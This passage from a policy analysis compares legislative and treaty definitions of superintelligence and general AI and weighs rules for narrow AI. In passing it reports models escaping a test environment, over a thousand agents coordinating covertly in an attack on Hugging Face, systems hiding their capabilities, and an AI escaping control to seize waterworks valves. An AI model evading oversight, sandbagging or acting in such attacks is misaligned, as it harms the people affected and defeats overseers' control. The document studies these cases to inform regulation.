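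Even so, the senators' definition does not quite fit its name, because a system at human level that works alone and can rewrite itself is roughly what Glenn calls "mid" AGI. The self-modification trait is also very loose, because the senators qualified it with "potentially", "capacity", "could" and "plausibly". If a model writes good software, its developer would struggle to prove that it lacks the potential to modify itself, and an examiner would struggle just as much to prove the opposite.

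### Definitions based on power over people

The campaign group ControlAI has drafted an *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* for Britain. Section 3 defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). This definition doesn't compare AI with people's abilities.

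The definition focuses on what its supporters fear, so a model can meet it despite doing badly at harmless tasks. But its verbs require very different levels of ability. Very little could neutralise an army, while criminals circumvent the police every day, as does software that helps them hide money. Only the condition of serious damage to national security excludes most such software. It is also unclear whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or just one. One is probably enough, because under Britain's Interpretation Act plural words generally include the singular.

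A bigger difficulty is that the power to defeat an authority depends partly on the authority. If the police replace their old software, a model that could have shut down their networks last week may no longer meet the definition of superintelligence, although nobody has altered it. In a treaty, this problem would grow with the number of parties. A system able to overwhelm the police of Tuvalu might do little damage to those of France. If drafters take the least protected state as the standard, they will put fairly ordinary hacking tools in the top tier, but if they take the best protected, a system could threaten dozens of governments before the definition applied to it.

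ControlAI's bill also defines precursors of superintelligence, evidently because its drafters saw how hard such power would be to prove in court. One group of precursors consists of skills: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. A system has to be able to use the skill "independently", meaning that people take only a nominal part or just carry out its directions. If a developer's work leads to a "material" improvement in one of these skills, the bill presumes a substantial risk that the work could produce superintelligence. An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase.

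This is much easier to prove than section 3 because examiners can test a model before and after a change. But it measures how much a model has improved rather than how good it is. Raising a model's hacking ability from very poor to mediocre may count as a meaningful increase, but continuing to run a model that already hacks superbly does not. A treaty would also need a minimum level of skill, or the presumption would apply to small university projects. The draft also contains a cross-reference error, since its explanation of when AI research is autonomous refers to itself when it presumably should refer to the previous subsection.

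A shorter British definition comes from an amendment that the MP Alex Sobel proposed to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes it as defining superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system must be able to do all three, so the models that got out of OpenAI's test environment would not qualify just because they escaped oversight for a while. No examiner has a measure of international stability, so a minister would have to make a political judgement. That is tolerable for an emergency power, which a minister uses when something is already going wrong, but it would be a poor basis for telling a company in advance which models it may train.

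The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets the highest threshold. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can demonstrate that ability in court, since a full demonstration would require destroying humanity. The draft therefore presumes that a developer who exceeds the compute limits without authorisation is working towards superintelligence.

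The presumption replaces a forecast with two facts that inspectors can establish from records: how much compute the developer used and whether it had permission. But if a laboratory trained an enormous weather model without a permit, the treaty would treat it as trying to build superintelligence, even though training on weather data could never produce that. Punishing the laboratory for the missing permit might be fair, but between states, an accusation of building a machine that could kill everyone is far more serious than one of training without a permit. A drafter who borrows the rule should decide whether the accused may rebut the presumption, and with what evidence.

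### Counting operations

Both American bills also use training compute, but they use it to define "advanced" AI, a wider class than superintelligence. Stan gives the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill as 10²⁵ operations or more. Hawley and Blumenthal set theirs above 10²⁶. At the rates of improvement that Genewein and colleagues report, better methods would make up this tenfold difference in 15 to 25 months.

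Hawley and Blumenthal would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. This requirement protects companies from sudden policy changes, but it could also leave the number in place long after it is out of date.

Even a count of operations needs careful wording. The senators' threshold applies to the "computing power" used to train a system, but their bill defines that term to include resources used to deploy and run AI. Developers could argue that only training counts, which is surely what the senators meant, but a regulator who wanted to cover a smaller model with heavy daily use could cite the definition. A treaty should count only the operations used in training, or set a separate limit for the computing used to run a finished model.

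Drafters also have to decide which compute counts toward a model's training. A developer can train a small model on answers written by a large one, giving it some of the large model's abilities for a fraction of the compute. If the treaty counts only the small model's own training, the developer can use this method to stay under the threshold. If it also counts all the compute that went into the large model, thousands of small firms that use such answers will exceed the threshold, including some whose models are harmless.

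### One model under nine definitions

The practical effect of these choices is easiest to see with a single model, M. M and its figures are invented, but its mix of strengths and weaknesses resembles that of leading systems in late 2026. M writes original mathematics and can translate a large program into another programming language, both of which AI had already done according to the report by Genewein and colleagues. It can work alone on software for a day or more and can break into badly defended networks. It completes two in five ordinary freelance jobs to a professional standard, but often misreads diagrams that a ten-year-old would understand. Its developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train it.

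Examiners now test M on 1,000 tasks in ten domains. It beats the median adult on all 700 tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and factual knowledge. It does worse than the median adult on all 300 tasks in the other six domains, which include reading diagrams and remembering earlier conversations. M therefore beats the median adult on 70% of tasks but in only 40% of domains.

| Definition | Does M fall within it? | What decides the answer |
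|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, summary of 3 September: matches or exceeds people across a broad range | Yes | Four large domains are a broad range |
| Sanders and Casar, bill of 23 September: exceeds people in most domains or tasks | Yes by tasks, no by domains | Which tasks examiners choose, and which people they compare M with |
| The same bill: able to destroy or disempower humanity | Not on this evidence | Nobody can test it directly |
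| Hawley and Blumenthal: three traits together | Arguably | Whether finishing two jobs in five counts as working "effectively" |
| ControlAI's British bill: able to damage national security by defeating authorities | Arguably | How well the British authorities protect their networks |
| Kill-switch amendment: able to compromise security, escape oversight and upend stability | Probably not | M would need all three abilities |
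| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft: able to destroy humanity | Not on this evidence, but the treaty may presume that its developer was aiming at such a system | Whether the developer exceeded the compute limits without permission |
| Sanders and Casar, "advanced" AI: at least 10²⁵ operations | Yes | Arithmetic |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, "advanced" AI: more than 10²⁶ operations | No | Arithmetic |

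The test in the bill of 23 September refers to most domains *or* tasks, so a prosecutor can choose to count tasks, which makes M superintelligence. M doesn't qualify under the press release, which mentions only domains. The count is also easy to change. If the examiners add 500 more diagram-reading tasks and M fails them all, it exceeds people in 700 tasks out of 1,500, or 47%, and is no longer superintelligence by either measure. If they compare M with mathematicians and programmers instead of the median adult, it may no longer come out ahead in many of the original 700 tasks.

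These disputes arise because M's abilities are uneven. If AI improved in every skill at the same rate, as a rough comparison with growing children suggests, it would surpass people in all of them at about the same time, and the choice of tasks would matter little. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. It argues that failing at seemingly obvious tasks doesn't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that excelling at one type of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show broad ability. M's trouble with diagrams is therefore weak evidence that it is safe, and its skill at mathematics is weak evidence that it could run a country.

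A treaty still has to turn many scores into one answer, and each way of doing so has a flaw. A "most domains" test works like a median and ignores margins, so a system could be a thousand times better than people in 49 domains, slightly worse in the other 51, and not count as superintelligent. If the treaty requires superiority in *every* domain, one harmless weakness will exempt a system indefinitely, and a developer might leave it in place on purpose. If superiority in *any* domain is enough, the treaty will cover pocket calculators, because they beat people at arithmetic. An average lets a high score in poetry make up for a low one in virology, although poetry has nothing to do with the danger.

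Drafters would do better to choose the domains by their danger and require a high standard in each. An annex could list attacks on computer systems, weapons design, manipulation and AI research, and set the standard at, say, the median result of 100 qualified specialists with the same tools and time. M's poor reading of diagrams would then matter only if a listed task required reading them. A system might meet this definition while remaining worse than people at most things, so it would no longer define superintelligence in the philosophers' sense. That seems acceptable for a treaty meant to prevent disasters.

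### When many agents act together

So far, M has been a single system, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once and let them share work. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), over a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide their coordination. Such a group may have abilities that none of its members has alone, and examiners who test only one copy will miss those abilities.

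Existing definitions handle groups of AIs badly. Hawley and Blumenthal define an AI system as a "particular" model, program or tool, which fits a single copy much better than a thousand. But their definition of superintelligence refers to "artificial intelligence" rather than an AI system, so a lawyer could argue that it includes groups. ControlAI's draft leaves unclear whether a "system" can have many parts. Bostrom's reason for leaving companies out of his definition might also exclude the swarms of agents that Miotti wants governments to ban. Measuring training compute doesn't help either, because a thousand copies of a finished model need no more training than one.

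British takeover law offers a useful precedent. Investors who cooperate to gain control of a company have to add their shares together, so they can't avoid the rules by each buying a small stake. A treaty could likewise treat AI agents as one system if they work towards a common goal and can exchange information or divide tasks. The test has to include cooperation, because otherwise a chatbot's unrelated conversations with a million customers would count as a single system.

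The rule would be hardest to apply to agents from different companies that start to cooperate online. Each developer might have tested its own agents properly, and none would have built the group. But for groups that one company runs, the treaty could require examiners to test the model in the largest group the company allows. If the company later raised the limit from 100 agents to 10,000, the model would need a new test even though it hadn't changed.

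### A changing vocabulary

Governments also change their terms for AI. Trump suggested "super intelligence" to the United Nations, and he has directed his administration to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. He said that "artificial" makes the intelligence "sound fake", according to Common Dreams. Under that instruction, a US agency would use "super intelligence" for software that reads X-rays as well as for the most advanced models.

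A treaty's own definition would not automatically apply to the export rules, company licences and yearly declarations that officials have to write. If a treaty required each state to declare all work on superintelligence, the United States could use its new vocabulary to declare every AI project in the country, and inspectors would have to search thousands of harmless entries for the few that mattered. Leaving the word undefined in the treaty would make the problem worse, because courts normally give such a word its ordinary meaning and may also consider how the parties have used it since they signed.

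American lawmakers have added other overlapping terms. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, in which Sen. Blackburn's office summarizes another bill, lists "Artificial General Intelligence", "Frontier AI Model" and "High-Risk AI System" as separately defined terms. One model might well be all three. The simplest protection is to give each legal class a neutral label that is unlikely to draw political objections, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with Schedules 1, 2 and 3. An AI treaty could define Class 1, 2 and 3 systems and use "superintelligence" only in the preamble, leaving the word otherwise to speeches.

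### Using each kind of evidence when it exists

A treaty can combine several definitions, applying each when the evidence for it is available. Before training, it can use compute to decide which projects a developer must report. After training, examiners can test the model for dangerous skills and place it in a class. An effect-based clause can cover a system that passes the tests but later turns out to be able to defeat a government's defences.

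The EU's AI Act already combines capability and compute in this way. It defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes the model has "high-impact capabilities", though the developer may argue that its model is an exception. M would count as general-purpose despite its trouble with diagrams, and its 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would trigger the presumption, without anyone having to decide whether M was as intelligent as a person.

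Passing a capability test is more reliable evidence than failing one. A model that breaks into a well-defended network plainly has that skill, but one that fails may lack the skill, may have been given poor tools by the examiners, or may have held back. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of "scheming behavior" includes hiding a system's true capabilities, so they expected that some systems might hold back. The annex should also name the body that sets the tasks rather than the tasks themselves, since developers could train their models on any published list.

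The treaty therefore needs a rule for systems whose class nobody has established. For models above the compute threshold, it is safer for the authority to treat a model as general until the developer shows that it can do only a limited set of tasks. The maker of a large protein model could probably show that quickly, but the developer of M could not. If the treaty instead defined narrow AI as everything that doesn't meet the definition of a higher tier, every untested model would be narrow, and a developer would gain by putting off its tests.

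## Setting rules for narrow AI

A treaty's narrow class would cover most of the world's AI products, including software that reads scans, screens job applicants and steers drones. The treaty can leave these systems to national law, bind states to common principles for them, or ban particular uses. It can also combine these approaches, and the right one for each use depends mainly on who would be harmed if a state did nothing.

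National governments already have rules for much of the work that narrow AI does. The narrow systems that Glenn counts as superhuman include programs that fly planes, prepare tax returns and analyse legal documents, and governments regulated all of those jobs before software could do them. An aviation authority also knows more about flying than a new AI agency would. Glenn adds that an international standards committee led jointly by the United States and China was already working on narrow AI. Harm from narrow AI also tends to stay within the country that approved it. If Japan approves a faulty AI system for reading medical scans, most of the victims will be patients in Japan, and other governments have little reason to interfere.

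Common principles make more sense when states trade in AI products or share police data, and need some assurance about one another's safeguards. A treaty ban is worthwhile when one state's conduct harms another state's people, because the second state can't protect them through its own laws alone. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of talks on autonomous weapons, Bangladesh's delegate argued that states limit weapons when doing so serves their security better than keeping them.

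### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. In May 2024 it adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI, which is also open to states outside Europe, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024).

The treaty has no separate tiers for narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence. Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which would cover both a program that ranks benefit claims and a superintelligence. The duties depend on what people do with the system, not on how many domains it outperforms people in. The treaty covers activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and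 Article 1 requires governments to match their measures to how severe and how likely the harm is. A court would need many more safeguards if it used a chatbot to advise on bail than if it used the same chatbot to draft press releases.

Suppose a city uses a program to choose which families to investigate for welfare fraud. Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, the state would have to make sure that someone assesses the program's risks, that the program respects privacy and equality, and that a family it flags can get enough information to contest the decision and complain to an authority. States must also protect democratic institutions and set requirements for transparency and oversight, which include identifying AI-generated content, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. They must consider whether to ban uses they find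 incompatible with human rights, but the convention itself bans none.

The convention also sets no error rates or testing methods. One state could allow the fraud program with yearly checks, another could prohibit it, and both might comply. Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција* reports that North Macedonia's justice minister, Igor Filkov, especially welcomed this flexibility when the country signed in May 2026. The flexibility makes the convention easier to join but also makes a breach harder to prove.

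The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3 obliges each state to address the risks "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose" of the convention, and to declare how it will do so. The declarations listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* vary widely. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures" without naming any. A firm that sells hiring software in both Oslo and Kyiv could therefore be clear about its duties under the treaty in Oslo but unsure of them in Kyiv.

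Article 3 also allows states not to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. It excludes national defence altogether. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exclusion suits most narrow AI, which causes harm when it is used. It would be a mistake to copy it into a ban on superintelligence, because people fear the research itself.

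The parties monitor compliance mainly through reports. Each must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. They settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention provides for no international inspectors or penalties. People in Council of Europe states can take human rights complaints to the European Court of Human Rights, but that court applies an older treaty and has no jurisdiction over signatories such as Canada, Japan and the United States.

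By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it, and China, India and Russia had not signed. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three, and at least four states still had to ratify. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, which starts with the fifth ratification. Although its wording is loose and its exclusions are broad, it would bind nobody until April 2027, almost three years after its adoption, even if the missing states all ratified in December 2026.

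### The talks on autonomous weapons

Talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons cover the military uses that the Council of Europe left out. That 1980 treaty has separate protocols on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 its parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

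Many governments had hoped for more. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a rule book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. In October, 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, but the Geneva convention decides by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames years of stalemate on states that used the consensus rule to block progress.

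GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks, but doesn't specify a level of intelligence. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI at all, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. The description would probably cover both Israel's Harpy, a flying weapon from the 1990s that searches for enemy radars and dives into them, and a superintelligence in charge of missiles. A rule built on this wording would therefore apply to narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence.

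According to a United Nations transcript, the experts' chair, Robert in den Bosch, said in September 2026 that the description depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. The description does not compare weapons with people, though it may sound like a capability-based definition of AI. It covers weapons that choose their targets badly as well as those that choose them well.

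Delegates argued for longer about how precisely a person must choose the target. On the chair's reading, the description covers a weapon that can select its own targets from any tanks it finds, but not one that can attack only a particular formation its operators have identified, such as one column of tanks. Ireland objected that the exception creates a loophole, because an operator's judgement becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the farther it travels. For example, civilian cars may join a purely military column in the hours after the operator identifies it.

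The December draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. For other autonomous weapons, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also ensure the weapons cannot significantly change their own mission without human intervention, for example by learning during an operation. In another United Nations transcript, Switzerland's delegate called this combination of bans and limits a "two-tier approach". The tiers depend on whether anyone may use a weapon at all, not on whether its AI is narrow, general or superintelligent.

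Russia sees no need for new restrictions. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, its delegate argued that the law of war already applies and that autonomous weapons have big advantages for complying with it. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told Alabama Public Radio that letting an algorithm decide who dies crosses a moral line, and that better technology cannot fix this. Drafters must decide which objection the treaty rests on. If the objection is that machines make mistakes, the treaty needs an accuracy standard, which a good enough weapon could meet. But if people must always make the decision to kill, the treaty has to prohibit weapons that make that decision, however accurate they are. The Red Cross wants bans on both grounds, covering unpredictable weapons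 and any that directly target people.

The text became weaker in September, when In den Bosch removed a paragraph from the December draft that told states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He removed it because some delegations would not accept "shall", while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He left the matter to possible future negotiations. Without such a duty, a state could stockpile these weapons and be trusted not to use them, though a government losing a war would find it hard to hold back.

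### Narrow systems that are dangerous

A drone's targeting program may do nothing except recognise vehicles in camera images. That makes it as narrow as a program that reads scans, but it doesn't make it low-risk. According to UN figures cited by Alabama Public Radio, drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. People still controlled those drones, at least remotely, so the figure is evidence about drones more than about autonomy. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute warned in the same report that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons.

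Biological design tools are just as hard to fit into a low-risk tier. These models learn from the sequences of genes or proteins and propose new ones. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used a family of these models called Evo to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses do not infect people. Evo's developers had also chosen to keep viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its original training data, but another team could include them.

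Evo cannot write an email, so any test of breadth would put it in the narrow tier. A compute threshold designed for chatbots would also miss it. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. At six operations per parameter for each letter, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the 10²⁵ in the Sanders and Casar bill. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used two thresholds. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the limit for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Evo 2's training took about 22 times that lower limit. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a treaty could use the same method. Since the lower limit would also cover harmless models of crop genes, exceeding it should lead to a report and a safety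 test rather than a ban.

If both the Council of Europe convention and an instrument based on the Geneva draft were in force, they would still leave gaps.

| Narrow system | Council of Europe convention | Autonomous weapons instrument |
|---|---|---|
| A city's welfare-fraud program | Covered | Not covered |
| A private bank's credit scoring | Covered, by means the state chooses | Not covered |
| An intelligence service's face recognition | The state may leave it out on national security grounds | Not covered |
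| An army drone that chooses its own targets | Not covered, because it concerns national defence | Covered |
| A gene-design model that a university has released | Covered only if its use threatens rights, democracy or the rule of law | Not covered |

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 partly fills the last gap by forbidding states to develop or stockpile biological weapons, whatever software they use. But it has no inspectorate and no specific rules for design tools.

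### What an exemption would cost

A treaty on general AI and superintelligence could exempt narrow AI. This would keep the text short and would spare minor applications, which was also one of Llerena's aims. But it would also exempt the gene-design model and the drone, whose potential for harm has little to do with how many tasks they can do.

The exemption would also cover systems that a more capable AI might one day control. Glenn expects many narrow systems to run the infrastructure of cities, with general AI managing them. If the treaty regulated the general AI but required no security for the program that opens the valves at a waterworks, a hacker or an AI that escaped control could easily take over the valves.

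Developers could also exploit the exemption. A company might sell one program that plans, another that breaks into networks and a third that passes messages between them. Each would be narrow, but a customer who connected them would have something much closer to a general agent. A rule that treats cooperating agents as one system would cover this combination only if it took priority over the exemption.

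A drafter can keep most of the benefits by exempting narrow AI from particular duties and not from the whole treaty. If narrow systems are Class 1, the clause could read:

> A Class 1 system is exempt from licensing unless it has a capability listed in Annex A or operates as part of a Class 2 or Class 3 system. No exemption applies to a use prohibited in Annex B.

A scan reader would need no licence under this clause. Evo would need one if Annex A listed the design of viral genomes, and the planning program would need one once someone connected it to the others. Annex B could ban a drone even if its AI were narrow. Somebody would still have to keep the annexes up to date, but most developers of narrow AI would only have to check two lists.

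### Courts, regulators and inspectors

Even with those exceptions, national authorities would do nearly all the enforcement for narrow AI. A student can train a small image classifier on a laptop, and copying it costs almost nothing. Inspecting advanced chips may help with the largest models, but it would not detect that student's work. Many of the harms are visible, though, such as a car crash or a tumour that a program missed and a doctor later found, and the victims can sue in a national court.

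Proving the case can be difficult because a patient rarely knows how the software works. The EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, count software as a product. They allow a court to presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. A treaty could extend similar rules to more countries and require states to share evidence when the developer and the victim are in different countries.

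Some harms are invisible to the people who suffer them. Suppose a hiring program rejects 60 of every 100 qualified women and 50 of every 100 equally qualified men. Each woman sees only her own rejection, and the pattern appears only in the employer's records. Requiring the employer to keep those records and show them to a regulator would help these women more than an international inspection would.

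There are also far too many products for international inspectors to examine. By 2025, the American medical regulator alone had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear material, carries out roughly 3,000 inspections a year worldwide. An AI agency with the same capacity would use about a third of it to visit the maker of each of these devices once a year, and would mostly repeat tests the regulator had already required.

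International inspection is worthwhile where a state may have reason to hide something that could hurt people in other countries. For biological tools, the best place to inspect may be the companies that make DNA to order, because a dangerous design can't hurt anyone until somebody builds it. Those companies use software to screen orders, but in 2025 a team led by Microsoft showed that AI could redesign known toxins so that such software missed many of them. Inspectors could place disguised test orders and see which companies filled them.

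Autonomous weapons are harder to inspect. The same drone may wait for a person's approval or attack without it, depending on a software setting that an army can change after the inspectors leave. Inspecting the code would help only until the next update, and states are unlikely to allow it. In September, Turkey said for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. National courts offer little help, because the victims are often foreigners and states are generally immune from suits in other countries' courts. The December draft relies on each state to investigate its own incidents. A stronger treaty could require armies to keep sealed logs of who approved each attack, and let outside experts open them when another state alleges an unlawful strike.

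## Setting rules for general AI

Exempting narrow AI from licensing matters only if the treaty licenses other AI, and advocates of tiers want it to license general AI. They have proposed six main measures: national licensing, testing before release, certification, an international observatory, incident reporting and limits on AI that improves itself. Most of these proposals come from an expert panel and a set of surveys that Jerome Glenn led. The European Union already regulates many of the models these measures would cover, without having decided what counts as general AI.

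### The 2025 panel report

Glenn's panel worked for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents that dates from 1992. Despite its name, the Council is not a UN organ and cannot bind the UN or any government. The blogger dw2 (2025) compares it to Britain's House of Lords in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, and Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel* calls it a nonprofit. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* nevertheless attributed the panel's warning to the United Nations.

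The eight other members included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Lan Xue, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. Their terms of reference appear in the annex to UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), the Dutch edition of the report. The Council wanted them to concentrate on AI that nobody had yet built and to mobilise the General Assembly, so the report was meant to persuade governments as well as inform them.

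The panel's report contains three definitions of general AI (AGI). In the summary, AGI equals or surpasses human intelligence in "diverse" cognitive tasks, while in the introduction it must do so in *most* cognitive tasks. The annex follows Glenn's description, under which AGI must also be able to edit its own code and act autonomously, but acknowledges that no definition is generally accepted. A system could easily meet the first definition and fail the third, so a drafter can't simply copy "the panel's definition" into a treaty.

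The panel wanted a special session of the General Assembly to consider four measures:

1. A global observatory would track research relevant to AGI and warn governments early.
2. An international system would identify best practices and certify AGI as secure and trustworthy.
3. A framework convention on AGI would set shared aims and flexible protocols. Unlike the two-section convention in the 2024 open letter, it would not cover narrow AI.
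4. A feasibility study would examine whether the UN should have an AGI agency.

The convention would have the risk tiers that Glenn still asks for, from standards and licences up to joint research facilities. Besides red lines, it would have tripwires, which are abilities that trigger a response when they appear. The panel did not specify how many tiers there should be, what would put a system in each, or who would decide. Glenn's later division into early, mid and later AGI could supply three tiers, but he attaches no duties to them in his slides. The joint facilities also need more thought, because scientists from many countries would learn how to build the riskiest systems and could take that knowledge home.

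The panel submitted the report to the President of the General Assembly, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). That September, the Council discussed AGI over dinner with the Assembly's new president, Annalena Baerbock, and in *Mini Trip Report*, Glenn (2025) expected briefings for member states to follow. But in May 2026, Glenn still listed the special session and the agency study as matters for discussion.

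The UN has done more about AI as a whole than about general AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved a scientific panel of 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed (InfoCom, *Ο ΟΗΕ διορίζει σαράντα διεθνείς επιστήμονες για την AI*, 2026). In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Donmez, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, 2026). Both carry out the Global Digital Compact of 2024, so neither is a response to Glenn's report. Glenn's convention also faces American opposition. In his September speech to the Assembly, Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" that his country would not accept (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

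### The Millennium Project's surveys

The panel's ideas resemble those in an earlier study by Glenn's own organisation, The Millennium Project. The study's first phase gathered the views of 55 experts and prominent figures on 22 questions. The team interviewed only about 25 of them and took the views of the other 30 from existing material (The Millennium Project, *AGI Global Governance Study*, 2023). Participants could choose which questions to answer (Heinonen and Pättikangas, *International Governance Issues of the Transition*, 2023). The first phase is therefore a collection of opinions and can't show how many experts agreed on anything.

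In the second phase, from 15 November to 31 December 2023, participants scored possible rules in an online questionnaire. They could read one another's comments and change their own answers, a method called Real-Time Delphi. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) gives the results for 41 measures (the project often rounds this to 40) and five models of global governance.

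Glenn's essay gives the number of survey participants as 299, from 47 countries, while The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* gives 335, from 65. The survey report accounts for most of the difference. It records that 338 people from 65 countries signed in, but only 229 answered at least one question. The larger figure therefore seems to include people who signed in but answered nothing. The smaller figure apparently covers only those who answered, since the participants listed with their home cities in the appendix come from exactly 47 countries, and "299" is probably a misprint for 229.

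For each measure, the report gives the share of raters who scored it 9 or 10 out of 10. These are the four highest results, the three lowest, and four others that matter for a treaty:

| Measure | Scored 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable a human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
| No unauthorised person or machine can operate or change an AGI | 73% |
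| People and automatic systems can turn an AGI off when it breaks the rules | 70% |
| The developer proves safety before certification | 57% |
| Authorised outsiders carry out unannounced inspections and tests | 47% |
| An AGI improves or copies itself only under human supervision | 41% |
| Countries license AGI | 39% |
| Software inside each AGI audits it continuously | 29% |
| An AGI has a "rich self-reflective and compassionate capability" | 29% |
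| The UN agency learns from the checks in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties | 28% |

Participants were keener on simple limits for machines than on institutions to enforce them. Two of Glenn's main ideas, licences and continuous audits, did poorly. However, a low figure doesn't prove opposition, because the measure counts only top marks. If every participant had given licensing an 8, it would have scored 0%. Wording also mattered, as 74% gave top marks to making an AGI identify itself as AI, but only 60% to making it specify that its output came from an AGI. Some scores were also tactical. One participant gave a 10 to watching for signs of superintelligence mostly because a high score would encourage discussion of it.

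The five governance models received similar ratings for effectiveness. The highest rated was a body of governments, companies and others that would use narrow AI systems to help monitor AGI. Of 179 raters, 90 thought its effectiveness would be high or very high. The lowest rated was a UN agency with one division for narrow AI and another for general AI, which 78 of 190 raters put in those two categories. Several participants objected that the two kinds of AI would be hard to tell apart. The low rating counts only weakly against tiered rules, because the gap between first and last was about nine percentage points, and even in a random sample of this size, chance alone could move each figure by seven points.

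The participants were not a random sample. The Millennium Project published an open invitation with an access code, and *Invitation to participate in AGI global governance real time* made the same offer on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI. Among participants who gave their sex, 76% were men. About 39% came from Europe and 3% from Africa, and Glenn himself was on the participant list. Participants could also read other people's comments before answering, so their answers weren't independent.

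A self-selected panel is useful to a negotiator mainly as a source of objections, because its answers can't show what AI experts think in general, still less what governments would sign. For instance, participants pointed out that turning off an AGI could be destructive if it ran essential services, and that attackers could use the off-switch as a weapon. A treaty could address both problems by requiring hospitals and power companies to show that they can operate without the AI.

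### Licensing and testing

Under the surveyed design, developers would apply to a national authority for a licence, the authority would audit their systems, and a UN agency would certify that each country's licensing procedure was good enough. One participant compared this to aviation, where countries license their own pilots and mechanics under rules they coordinate through the UN.

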